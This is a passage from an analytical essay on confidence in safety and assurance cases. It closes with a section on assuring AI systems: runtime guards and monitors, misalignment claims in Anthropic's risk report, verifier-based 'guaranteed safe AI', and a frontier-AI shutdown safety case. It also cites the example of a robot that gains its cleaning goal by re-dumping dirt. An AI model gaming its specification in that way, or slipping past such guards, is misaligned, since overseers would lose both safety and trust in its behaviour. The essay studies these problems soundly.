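This rule does not require independence, and it is the same inequality that combined the two kinds of doubt. With ten premises at 0.99 each, the product rule gives about 0.904 and the sum of doubts gives 0.90. With a hundred such premises, the product rule gives about 0.37 and the sum of doubts gives only a lower bound of zero. To keep the result at 0.90 by adding doubts, the developers would need an average confidence of 0.999 across the hundred premises.

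These results are mathematically sound but awkward to use. The confidence at the top depends only on the numbers at the leaves, so developers can completely rearrange the argument without changing that confidence. Deleting a premise raises it. With nine premises at 0.99, the product rule gives 0.914, which is higher than with ten. A team could therefore appear to improve its case by leaving out the braking tests on wet roads.

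Bloomfield and Rushby answered that if the wet-road tests are necessary, deleting them breaks the argument, and a person has to repair it and reconsider the confidence in the remaining steps. If the tests are unnecessary, they argued, they should not have been included. But developers often include extra evidence because it makes a claim more credible, and both rules treat such evidence as one more thing that could be wrong. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper saying they no longer recommend either rule for general use.

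### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Other methods had done no better. In a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Most of the others used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar. In that theory, a person who sees a blurred traffic light can put some belief on "red or yellow" without dividing it between the two colours. Graydon and Holloway changed some of the numbers in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

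Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, go through the main counterexamples. In one, a system is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards, and a further claim states that the list of hazards is complete. Changing the confidence in that further claim barely affects the result:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety under the original method | Confidence if completeness is a factor in a product |
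|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

Under the original method, a certifier who is almost sure that the developers have missed a hazard would still be 86 per cent confident that the system is safe. The last column comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who multiply the 90 per cent confidence in the other claims by the confidence in completeness.

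In another counterexample, nineteen of twenty subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence. Many methods give a high overall figure that hides the weak subclaim. A third counterexample concerns methods that take an average. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but dividing the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent without any new information.

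Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people use these methods both to measure how strong an argument is and to decide whether it is sound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers instead judge soundness first and calculate a probability only if the argument passes. A case with a 0.01 per cent chance that its hazard list is complete would fail the soundness check, and so would one with a very weak subclaim.

This answers the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. Reviewers might accept a subclaim while being only 80 per cent sure of it. If the other nineteen are at 99 per cent, the average is 98 per cent, which again almost hides the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example of dividing claims contrived, because each of ten smaller test campaigns would give less confidence than the full campaign. That is a good reason to expect honest assessors not to divide claims this way, but the calculation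 still allows it.

### The method that replaced the two rules

The new method starts from concerns, which are possible situations in which a claim would be false. Each concern has a probability, and evidence eliminates some concerns. Unlike the Baconian count of defeaters, the method gives more weight to likelier concerns. At each step, the assessors ask how the subclaims together eliminate concerns about the parent claim, and choose a calculation that fits the answer.

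Two subclaims may cover the same concerns in different ways. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis independently gives 90 per cent. The claim is in doubt only where both methods leave a concern, so the assessors multiply the doubts (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005) and get a combined confidence of 99.5 per cent. The old product rule, which multiplies the confidences, would have given 85.5 per cent, which is lower than either method gives alone.

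Subclaims may instead cover separate concerns. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from another alone, and 10 per cent from everything else, including the two hazards together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, the average weighted by risk is 90.5 per cent.

In a third arrangement, each subclaim depends on the one before. For example, a car might detect worn tyres and warn the driver, who then replaces them. The product rule is right for this arrangement, so the assessors multiply the confidence that the car detects the wear, the confidence that it warns the driver if it detects the wear, and the confidence that the driver replaces the tyres if warned.

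The choice of calculation matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several to three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply 0.9 by conditional values of 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.761 |
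| They cover separate concerns, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Take the weighted average | 0.865 |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| They cover the same concerns independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, so misjudging how the subclaims are related can cause a far larger error than misjudging the confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors who are unsure of the relationship try the alternatives and investigate further if the difference matters.

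After combining the subclaims, the assessors multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. For testing and static analysis, the side-claim is that the two are sufficiently diverse and independent. At 90 per cent confidence in it, the overall figure falls from 99.5 to just under 90 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, so extra evidence can still lower the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But if the methods are not independent, the assessors still have the test results. If the side-claim concerns only independence, a fairer calculation is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent.

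The weighted average has a more serious problem. It correctly gives the probability that the system will cope with the next hazardous situation, which belongs to just one of the three groups, but a safety case usually claims that the system handles all three. The probability that three statements are all true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, which is 80 per cent in the example, yet the average is 90.5 per cent. A certifier who reads that average as the probability that the system is safe will be too confident. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, because both are very sensitive to a single weak subclaim.

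Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building a Bayesian network by hand for subclaims with complicated dependencies. Their example is software that has passed its tests. Passing means little if the test oracle, which decides whether each result is right, is unreliable. The oracle and the software both derive from the same specification, so a mistake in it can affect both. In their model, the oracle was the weak point, and requiring a more testable specification made the tests much better at exposing bad software. Nobody can generate such a network automatically from an assurance argument, because the argument does not record these dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby say they invented the probabilities, and they consider the relationships more important than the exact values.

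### Whether certifiers should use numbers at all

Words can mislead too. The statistician David Spiegelhalter has described how officials' different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

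Practitioners are mostly unenthusiastic about quantifying confidence in assurance cases. Simon Diemert and colleagues found that many doubted whether a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number", or whether the methods gave trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They argue that confidence cannot be a single measurement, and they treat probability as secondary to soundness and the search for defeaters. They expect probability to be most useful for comparisons, such as deciding how much evidence developers can omit for a less dangerous system, or which part of a case most needs more work.

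A single probability also cannot distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence. An assessor who knows nothing about a claim and one who has strong evidence on both sides may each put its probability at 0.5. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so the first assessor's opinion is all uncertainty, while the second's is half belief and half disbelief. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes rules for carrying such opinions from the evidence up to the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this approach a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, where developers must resolve any evidence against a claim before anyone calculates confidence in it. The approach may suit an unfinished case better, since its developers need to know whether to gather more evidence or change the design when confidence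 is low.

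## Whether two kinds of doubt are enough

Adding epistemic doubt to logic doubt gives a safe bound only if every doubt about a case is one or the other. In his 2013 conference paper, Rushby claimed that system safety involves "just two kinds of concern" and that engineers had long accepted this implicitly. But some doubts are hard to classify, including one about a step that nearly every safety case contains.

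### The same doubt written in two ways

In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum ask when a safety argument is properly formulated. Their example has one premise, that the developers have mitigated all identified hazards, and concludes that the system is safe. A reader who accepts the premise but not the conclusion seems to have a logic doubt.

Suppose a car has only two hazards, losing power assistance for the brakes and losing it for the steering. Tests show that drivers can cope with either loss by pressing the pedal or turning the wheel harder. The developers can complete the argument in two ways.

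| Part of the argument | With a broad rule | With an extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Drivers can cope with each loss alone | Drivers can cope with each loss alone |
| Extra premise | None | Drivers who can cope with each loss alone can cope with both together |
| Rule | A car is safe if drivers can cope with each of its hazards alone | A car is safe if drivers can cope with its hazards, alone and together |
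| Conclusion | The car is safe | The car is safe |

A reviewer points out that a flat battery would remove both kinds of assistance, and that many drivers may be unable to press hard and turn hard at the same time. The reviewer is objecting to a step in the reasoning if the developers wrote the broad rule, but to a premise if they wrote the extra premise. PVS would accept both versions, and engineers would investigate the same worry in the same way, by tracing the wiring and putting drivers in a simulator without any assistance.

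If "logic doubt" means doubt about a step, Rushby's division partly describes how somebody wrote the argument. The division is more useful if we classify doubts by what would settle them. A doubt is epistemic if settling it requires more facts about the system or its world, and a logic doubt if it only requires thinking harder about what the case already states. By this test, the worry about the flat battery is epistemic in both versions.

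The braking example shows the opposite. The engineers claimed a stopping distance of 45 metres but left out the distance the car covers before full braking begins. They could have made their argument valid by adding a premise that this distance is at most 2.1 metres. A reader would then be objecting to a premise, but could still refute it without testing the car, because the engineers' own figures allow the car to cover 2.8 metres in that time. The mistake is therefore a logic error whether they omit the premise or state it.

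Assurance 2.0 also lets people choose where to record a doubt. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to record a suspicion that a step lacks something. The doubter can mark the step as inductive, attach a defeater to it, or add an unsupported subclaim that stands for whatever is missing. Only the third turns the doubt into a premise.

Some doubts about security are hard to classify by asking what would settle them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the worry that advances elsewhere might make a cryptographic key too short. If the advance is a faster computer, the doubt is about the world. If it is a faster method of calculation, the doubt is about mathematics, and in principle a proof could settle it. Developers without such a proof have to treat the difficulty of the calculation as a premise, supported by the failure of many capable people to find a faster method. For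 them the doubt works like an epistemic one, so doubts should be classified by what could settle them in practice.

### Doubts about the prover and the translation

Doubt about a theorem prover can also be classed as either kind. In IronFleet, the program that managed verification failed to detect a crash in the prover and reported every program as correct. Someone who regards the proof as part of the argument will call this a failure of reasoning and class it as logic doubt. Assurance 2.0 treats the prover's result as evidence, so the same fault makes the evidence unreliable and falls under epistemic doubt.

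Some of the doubt about a prover is mathematical, such as whether its rules of inference could lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The rest concerns whether the program on a particular computer follows those rules. Engineers can test the program, review it or prove it correct, but a proof needs another checker that they have to trust. Eventually they have to rely on evidence, such as a long record of use or agreement between two independently written checkers. Rushby's 2010 lecture notes refer readers to a paper by Shankar on the assurance of verification systems.

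Machine checking therefore replaces doubts about many steps with doubt about one tool, and that doubt is partly epistemic. This is usually a good exchange because a widely used prover has many users looking for faults, and a repair benefits them all, whereas few people outside a project will check the steps of its safety case.

The translation from prose into formulas is harder to place. Suppose the developers write that "a safeguard protects the car against every hazard". Let P(s, h) mean that safeguard s protects against hazard h. The sentence could mean either of these:

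- Every hazard has some safeguard: ∀h ∃s P(s, h).
- One safeguard covers every hazard: ∃s ∀h P(s, h).

The formula for one safeguard is much stronger. If the developers meant the weaker statement but somebody entered the stronger one, PVS could prove that the car stays safe when all but one of its safeguards fail. Somebody has to ask the developers which meaning they intended, because neither more tests of the car nor a proof would show it.

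Rushby counts the interpretation of premises and conclusions as epistemic, but he also describes epistemic material as knowledge about "the system and its place in the world". That description does not clearly cover what an author meant by a sentence, so doubt about meaning is probably the best candidate for a third kind. Rushby can keep two kinds by letting "knowledge" include knowledge of what the words in the case mean. But then "epistemic" covers everything a prover cannot check, and the claim that there are exactly two kinds becomes true by definition.

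Keeping a separate record of doubts about meaning is useful because different people are needed to settle them. A brake engineer with test results can settle a doubt about deceleration, but checking a translation takes someone who can read both the formula and the engineers' prose. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently, and they are exploring whether language models could rewrite claims more uniformly. In their terms, a step is unsound if its justification supports a slightly different claim from the one written down, even though the argument is still valid.

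### Where Bloomfield and Rushby draw the line

In Assurance 2.0, validity depends only on the shape of the diagram, so everything else is a premise, including the reasoning steps. Bloomfield and Rushby call the reasoning steps a priori premises, which people believe because they understand the justification, and the evidential steps a posteriori premises, which people believe because of what somebody has observed.

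This moves most of what a reader would call doubt about reasoning out of logic in the strict sense. It also replaces the old boundary with one between understanding and observation, which is not always clear either. Take the case about Tim, the student who wants to drive a friend to a football game. It argues that Tim is a safe driver from four subclaims:

- He has met all the legal requirements for driving.
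- He has not had an accident.
- He has a reputation for driving safely.
- Nothing in his life is likely to make him drive less safely than usual.

Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to justify the step from these subclaims to the conclusion by developing a separate theory of safe driving by young men, which they expect to include some discussion of historical data, statistics and risk factors. The theory would rest largely on observation, so nobody could tell whether the four subclaims are enough to support the conclusion just by understanding them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in a footnote that the four topics could instead come from a hazard analysis and enter the argument as evidence. They say the principle is the same because the specialists work outside the argument in both arrangements. But the specialists' knowledge supports a reasoning step in the first arrangement and an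 evidential step in the second.

Their report also divides the doubts that remain in a finished case into three groups:

- Deductiveness doubts are about something missing from a step. For example, the designers of a system that tolerates two faults may worry that a third will occur.
- Evidential doubts are about evidence. For example, people may have wrongly dismissed some warnings from a static analysis tool as false alarms.
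- Interior doubts are about whether a step that seems deductive really applies in its context, perhaps because its written justification is unconvincing.

If the top claim is false, at least one of these doubts must have been right, provided that the developers have identified every doubt and the software has rejected invalid arguments. The probabilities therefore satisfy

P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

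With invented values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the bound is 0.04. Half of it comes from doubts about reasoning steps. These doubts remain even though a machine has confirmed that the argument is valid, and only people can reduce them.

The new boundaries can shift as well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to record the worry about a third fault. The developers can add an assumption that no more than two faults will occur and give it a probability, or they can attach an unresolved defeater to the step. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because it is a more open way to acknowledge the worry.

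The line between deductiveness doubts and interior doubts depends on whether a step is incomplete or wrong. This can affect the decision, because developers may accept a small deductiveness doubt as residual, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not let them accept a suspicion that a step is simply wrong. The broad rule about the car's hazards seems to be both incomplete and wrong, because it leaves out combinations of hazards. Developers who want to finish a case have an incentive to call such a rule incomplete rather than wrong.

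### Other ways to divide the doubts

Before Rushby proposed his division, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood had separated doubt about an argument's assumptions from doubt that remains because the evidence is limited. Suppose a reactor's protection system passes 4,600 random tests without a failure. If the tests resemble real demands, this gives 99 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. The remaining 1 per cent is doubt due to limited evidence, while doubt about whether the tests resemble real demands is doubt about an assumption. Rushby would call both epistemic, so the older division makes a distinction that his does not. However, it has no separate category for bad reasoning.

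In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed writing two linked arguments. A safety argument shows how the developers have dealt with the hazards, and a confidence argument shows why readers should trust the safety argument. The links, called assurance claim points, each mark an inference, a piece of evidence or a statement of context that the confidence argument must support. Rushby agrees that this separation makes arguments easier to read.

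The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting from rebutting defeaters, and Charles Weinstock and colleagues later added undermining ones. The meanings of these terms have varied. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for evidence that is inadequate to justify a claim, but in their 2024 report they use it in the usual sense, for an objection to a step. Rushby said in 2013 that the distinctions "are not sharp".

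Two doubts show how these schemes differ. One is that a car might lose its brake and steering assistance together. The other comes from *Assurance 2.0*, where a team claims its test oracle is sound because it validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed a little, and the old validation provides no information about the changed ones.

| Scheme | What it separates | Oracle validated on the old version | Both kinds of assistance lost together |
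|---|---|---|---|
| Rushby's original division | Knowledge and reasoning | Epistemic | Epistemic or logic, depending on the wording |
| Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0 | Deductiveness, evidential and interior doubts | Evidential | Deductiveness or interior |
| Defeaters, as in the 2024 report | Attacks on evidence, steps and claims | Undermining or undercutting | Undercutting, or rebutting if aimed at an extra premise |
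| Assurance claim points | Inferences, evidence and context | Evidence | Inference |
| Bloomfield and Littlewood's division | Assumptions and limited evidence | Assumption that the versions are alike | Assumption that the losses do not interact |

The schemes mostly place the problem with the oracle in the evidence or in an assumption about it. They differ more on the combined loss, because it concerns a general rule that depends on facts, and no scheme in the table removes that difficulty. Assurance claim points may be the easiest to apply, since the reviewer only has to say which part of the diagram is in doubt, but they do not show whether the doubt calls for a test or a calculation. Rushby's division is more useful for that, if people classify a doubt by what would settle it.

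### Leveson and confirmation bias

None of these schemes has a category for a biased author or an inattentive regulator, although the best-known criticism of safety cases is about people. Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, had made this criticism by 2011. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) examines how regulators differ in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and in the evidence they require. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), she identifies several problems with safety cases, including confirmation bias, in which people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is.

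In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that a safety case leads a regulator to adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it, when the regulator should act as their adversary. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why, if this bias is such a big problem, assessors in civil aviation do not suffer badly from it.

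A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), restates Leveson's point as the claim that regulators who rely on safety cases would be more likely to approve an unsafe system than regulators who check that developers have taken specific precautions. The writer is willing to consider this but objects to calling it confirmation bias. Another message in the thread reports that assessors seem to work the same way under both approaches, and that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator. Its writer had seen no systematic bias.

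These replies are informed, but they are weak evidence. People rarely notice their own confirmation bias, so an experienced assessor may not notice a bias shared by colleagues. Aviation's good record does not show that its assessors are unbiased either, because the required tests and reviews may catch mistakes even if the assessors are biased. A better comparison would be to give both kinds of regulator similar systems with known flaws and count how many each missed.

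Supporters of safety cases also take confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

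### Causes of doubt and kinds of doubt

Bias does not have to be a third kind of doubt. A biased author may accept a false premise, overlook a hazard or miss a gap in the reasoning, and the case then contains an epistemic or a logical flaw. Tiredness similarly causes programming mistakes, but programmers fix them by finding the errors in the code.

Rushby did not make this reply to Leveson, but it fits how he treats the subject. He mentions confirmation bias as a reason for reviewers to actively challenge the knowledge behind a case, not as another source of doubt. He also adopts an idea from Patrick Steele and John Knight, who treat an assurance case as a designed object that can have flaws. Approving an unsafe system because of such a flaw is a "certification accident". On this view, developers can investigate how bias and other causes introduce flaws into a case, just as they investigate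 hazards to the system.

The reply works for the contents of a case, but some flaws are hard to find without asking about their causes. Suppose a team makes twenty test stops, and the car needs more than 46 metres in two of them. The team decides that something must have gone wrong with those two and reports only the other eighteen. The flaw is epistemic, because the evidence is incomplete, but the reported distances are all accurate, so a reviewer who checks only those will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to ask how the team chose which results to report.

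Bloomfield and Rushby's advice on evidence partly helps with this. They want developers to package test results with a record of how they produced them, including the test suite and the software version, and perhaps to protect the package with a cryptographic checksum. A checksum would reveal a result that was changed later, but not a stop that the team never included. To catch that, a reviewer would need a list of planned tests that the team wrote before it saw any results.

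Knowing the cause also helps people choose a remedy. Rushby cites the theory that human reasoning evolved for evaluating what other people say, which would make confirmation bias natural when people build their own arguments. If so, telling authors to be objective will achieve less than giving the case to someone else to evaluate. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that outside reviewers usually become involved late and only occasionally. They therefore ask authors to consider the opposite claim whenever they assess evidence, and suggest that someone might write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. They also want to avoid excessive caution, which can lead developers to add useless evidence or assessors to reject good systems.

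### Organisational pressure

Organisational pressure can produce the same flaws as bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* finds that Leveson's criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and essentially a paperwork exercise. But pressure can also do harm without making the case flawed. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

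This objection fits neither of Rushby's kinds of doubt, because it is not about whether a particular claim is true. Even a perfectly honest safety case might take up time that engineers could have spent improving the brakes. Answering the objection requires comparing safety cases with other ways of regulating, and separating epistemic doubt from logic doubt helps little with that comparison.

Regulators can also fail to use a case properly. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists reliance on the culture of regulation among the main criticisms of the method, and attributes it to Rena Steinzor. An experienced practitioner raised a similar concern with Rushby. He feared that regulators without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case after probing minor details to show diligence. Rushby replied that standards also need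 competent and honest people, but conceded that the community that writes and uses a standard may give its users more support than people writing a solitary safety case can expect.

### A case that nobody can follow

Some readers may distrust an assurance case without being able to object to any part of it. A case typically runs to thousands of pages, and a certifier may not know whether the important premises are true because the premises are too hard to find. Machine checking does not solve this problem and may make it worse if the certifier cannot read the formulas.

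Rushby gives an assurance case two purposes, reasoning and communication, and his two kinds of doubt concern the reasoning. Even a sound case fails to communicate if the people who have to decide cannot understand it. He meant his switches to help them explore the case, but he listed reconciling the two purposes as a challenge for future research.

A certifier who cannot follow a case lacks knowledge about the case, but not necessarily about the system. One could call this epistemic doubt, but more braking tests would only add pages, while a shorter argument or a good summary might help. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors finish by writing a "sentencing statement", which they also describe as a case about the case. It sets out how the assessors understand the system and its problems, what they think of the case, and what they have decided. Other people can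 then check whether the assessors understood enough and whether their decision follows from that understanding. An assessor who cannot write the statement has a good reason to withhold approval, even without having found a false premise or an invalid step.

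## Assurance claims about AI systems

An assessor can follow every step of an assurance case and still understand little about how the system works. This is common when a critical part is a learned model, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers choose the network's structure and training data, but the training process sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to predict the network's behaviour in every new situation.

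With ordinary software, engineers can write a specification and prove that the program meets it. They usually cannot do this for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because nobody has a precise specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. A safety argument that relies on the network can still be valid. If the network detects every pedestrian in time and the car always brakes for a detected pedestrian, then the car always brakes for pedestrians in time. But nearly all the doubt is now about whether the network detects every pedestrian in time, and studying the network's design does little to resolve it.

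### Putting the trust in a guard

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers should rely on learned components as little as possible. Testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, so developers also need near-complete understanding of a system's critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would instead trust a guard, a simpler component that checks the system while it runs and intervenes if it breaks a safety rule. Engineers can build and assure the guard with conventional methods.

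One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft controlled by learned software. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. An ordinary navigation system can tell where it is, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Together, these two systems act as a guard. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a complex system with a simple backup applies here, and using it doesn't require understanding why the learned software would leave the area. If the software would do so on one flight in 1,000, and the probability that the guard has a fault is 0.01, the aircraft leaves the area on at most one flight in 100,000.

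A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to locate other road users. Conventional software can detect an obstacle ahead and brake, but this prevents only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could recognise more dangers, but it would also be hard to assure. If it uses the same picture of the road as the driving software, both will miss any pedestrian absent from that picture, and multiplying the two probabilities is no longer justified.

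Faulty perception can undermine a sensible rule. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", and later switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown. Because of these changes, it never established where she was heading, so even a perfectly programmed rule to brake for anything on a collision course would have failed.

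Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. In a car, a second learned system with its own perception could avoid most dangers early, for instance by changing lanes, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort. Developers would need only modest confidence in the second learned system, because the assurance case relies on it only to make emergency braking rare. They can also change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track so that it does not need to recognise pedestrians.

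Guards reduce epistemic doubt by removing the premise that the learned component behaves well. Developers must still show that the guard perceives the situation correctly and that its rules cover the hazards, and both claims are subject to epistemic doubt. The extra layers also add logic doubt, since engineers have to work out how the layers interact. For example, the driving software has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would set off the emergency brake.

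The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because nobody knows in advance what people will use it for. If a user asks the model to rewrite an essay, a guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker seeking help from someone committing plagiarism. Developers often build "guardrails" into the model itself, but these depend on the same understanding of the situation as the rest of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guardrails can help, but argue that nobody can assure the benefit. They ask developers to provide interfaces that let others attach external guards suited to each application.

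### Putting the trust in the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call the alternative the trustworthiness perspective. Its supporters claim assurance for the learned component itself, because developers have trained, tested, analysed or restricted it in suitable ways. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise some of this work for not realistically assessing the possible harm and the confidence needed. But they welcome the research, and they think practical systems will combine both approaches, since many guards need learned perception.

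The AI company Anthropic argues partly in this way about its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, sets out numbered claims about misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims or behaving in ways that its developers did not intend. One claim is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of argument:

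- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes behind these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of its alignment assessment make it unlikely.

All four are reasons to trust the model. Other claims in the report concern safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and restricted computing environments, so Anthropic does not rely on the model's good behaviour alone.

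Work on the model itself can reduce epistemic doubt about how often the model will try to do something harmful, which guards do not reduce. But the reasons developers can give for believing it has worked are often weak. For example, if a bank removes race from the data it uses to train a system for assessing loans, the system may still infer race from postcodes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assigning race at random during training might work better, but they regard this too as weak evidence unless valid statistical tests support it.

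Very rare faults are another problem. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of two systems that fail equally often but for different reasons.

| | System with fewer faults | System with many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each causes a failure | Once in 100 million demands | Once in 100 billion demands |
| How often the system fails | Once in a million demands | Once in a million demands |
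| Faults that appear within a billion demands | Nearly all | About 1% |

If developers repair each fault when it appears, the first system will be almost free of serious faults after a billion demands. The second will still fail about once in a million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby expect advanced language models to resemble the second system, so that small failures become less frequent while serious ones do not. The example does not show that this prediction is true, but it explains why a long series of repairs may give false comfort.

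### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three components, which they hope will give AI systems something closer to a proof of safety. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

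For a self-driving car, the world model would describe how the car moves and brakes on different roads and how other road users behave. The specification might be that the car never hits a pedestrian. The verifier could check each action the driving software proposes and reject any that might lead to a collision. A proof can cover every situation in the world model, whereas a test covers one. The verifier's check also doesn't require anyone to understand how the software chose the action. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about AI systems that produce designs, which engineers can accept if an assured tool verifies the result.

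This proposal closely matches Rushby's division. Epistemic doubt covers whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification captures what people need. The verifier addresses logic doubt, except for doubt about the verifier itself.

The main objection is that the proof depends on the world model. If that model omits worn tyres, the verifier may correctly prove that the modelled car will stop in time, but the real car may still hit someone. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposal speculative. They say of guards in general that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". A world model for a car has to include roads, weather and traffic. A world model for a general-purpose AI system might have to include how millions of people will respond to the system's advice, and nobody knows how to describe that accurately.

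A specification can fail in a similar way. In a well-known example, a robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. A verifier would confirm that this behavior meets the specification, and a faster prover would not solve this problem or the earlier one.

The proposal makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers can compare the world model with observations and correct it. This advantage is smaller if the world model is itself a large neural network, because developers would then have replaced doubt about one learned model with doubt about another.

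### A trial of Assurance 2.0 on frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an existing outline of a safety case for one of the most capable kinds of general-purpose AI. The top claim of the case is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The case is an inability argument, meant to show that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. They followed the order of Assurance 2.0, first building an argument from deductive steps and weighed evidence, then searching for defeaters, and finally assessing the remaining doubts.

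One part of their example is the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The supporting claims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company shuts the system down within one more day. A side-claim is that there is no delay between these stages. The step is valid because the three periods add up to seven days.

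The defeaters concern the premises. Attackers have sometimes kept new methods hidden for many weeks, so monitoring may not detect an attack within a day. Managers might also ignore the shutdown procedure because of commercial pressure. Another part of the example notes that no earlier new attack caused more than a billion dollars of damage in its first seven days, and assumes that an attack using AI won't either. That step needs the further premise that future attacks will resemble past ones. Barrett and colleagues invented these details as an illustration and do not present them as a strong case.

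Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubt to the three kinds of residual doubt in Assurance 2.0. Contextual doubt arises from outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer does not control. For example, criminals might combine the AI system with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. This is epistemic doubt in Rushby's division, because it concerns the system's environment. The separate name is still useful, because contextual doubt can grow after release even if nobody changes the system or the case. Developers can state the conditions they assumed and monitor whether those conditions still hold.

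Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to put probabilities on doubts about the future. In this method, experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers used 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini as the experts, with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

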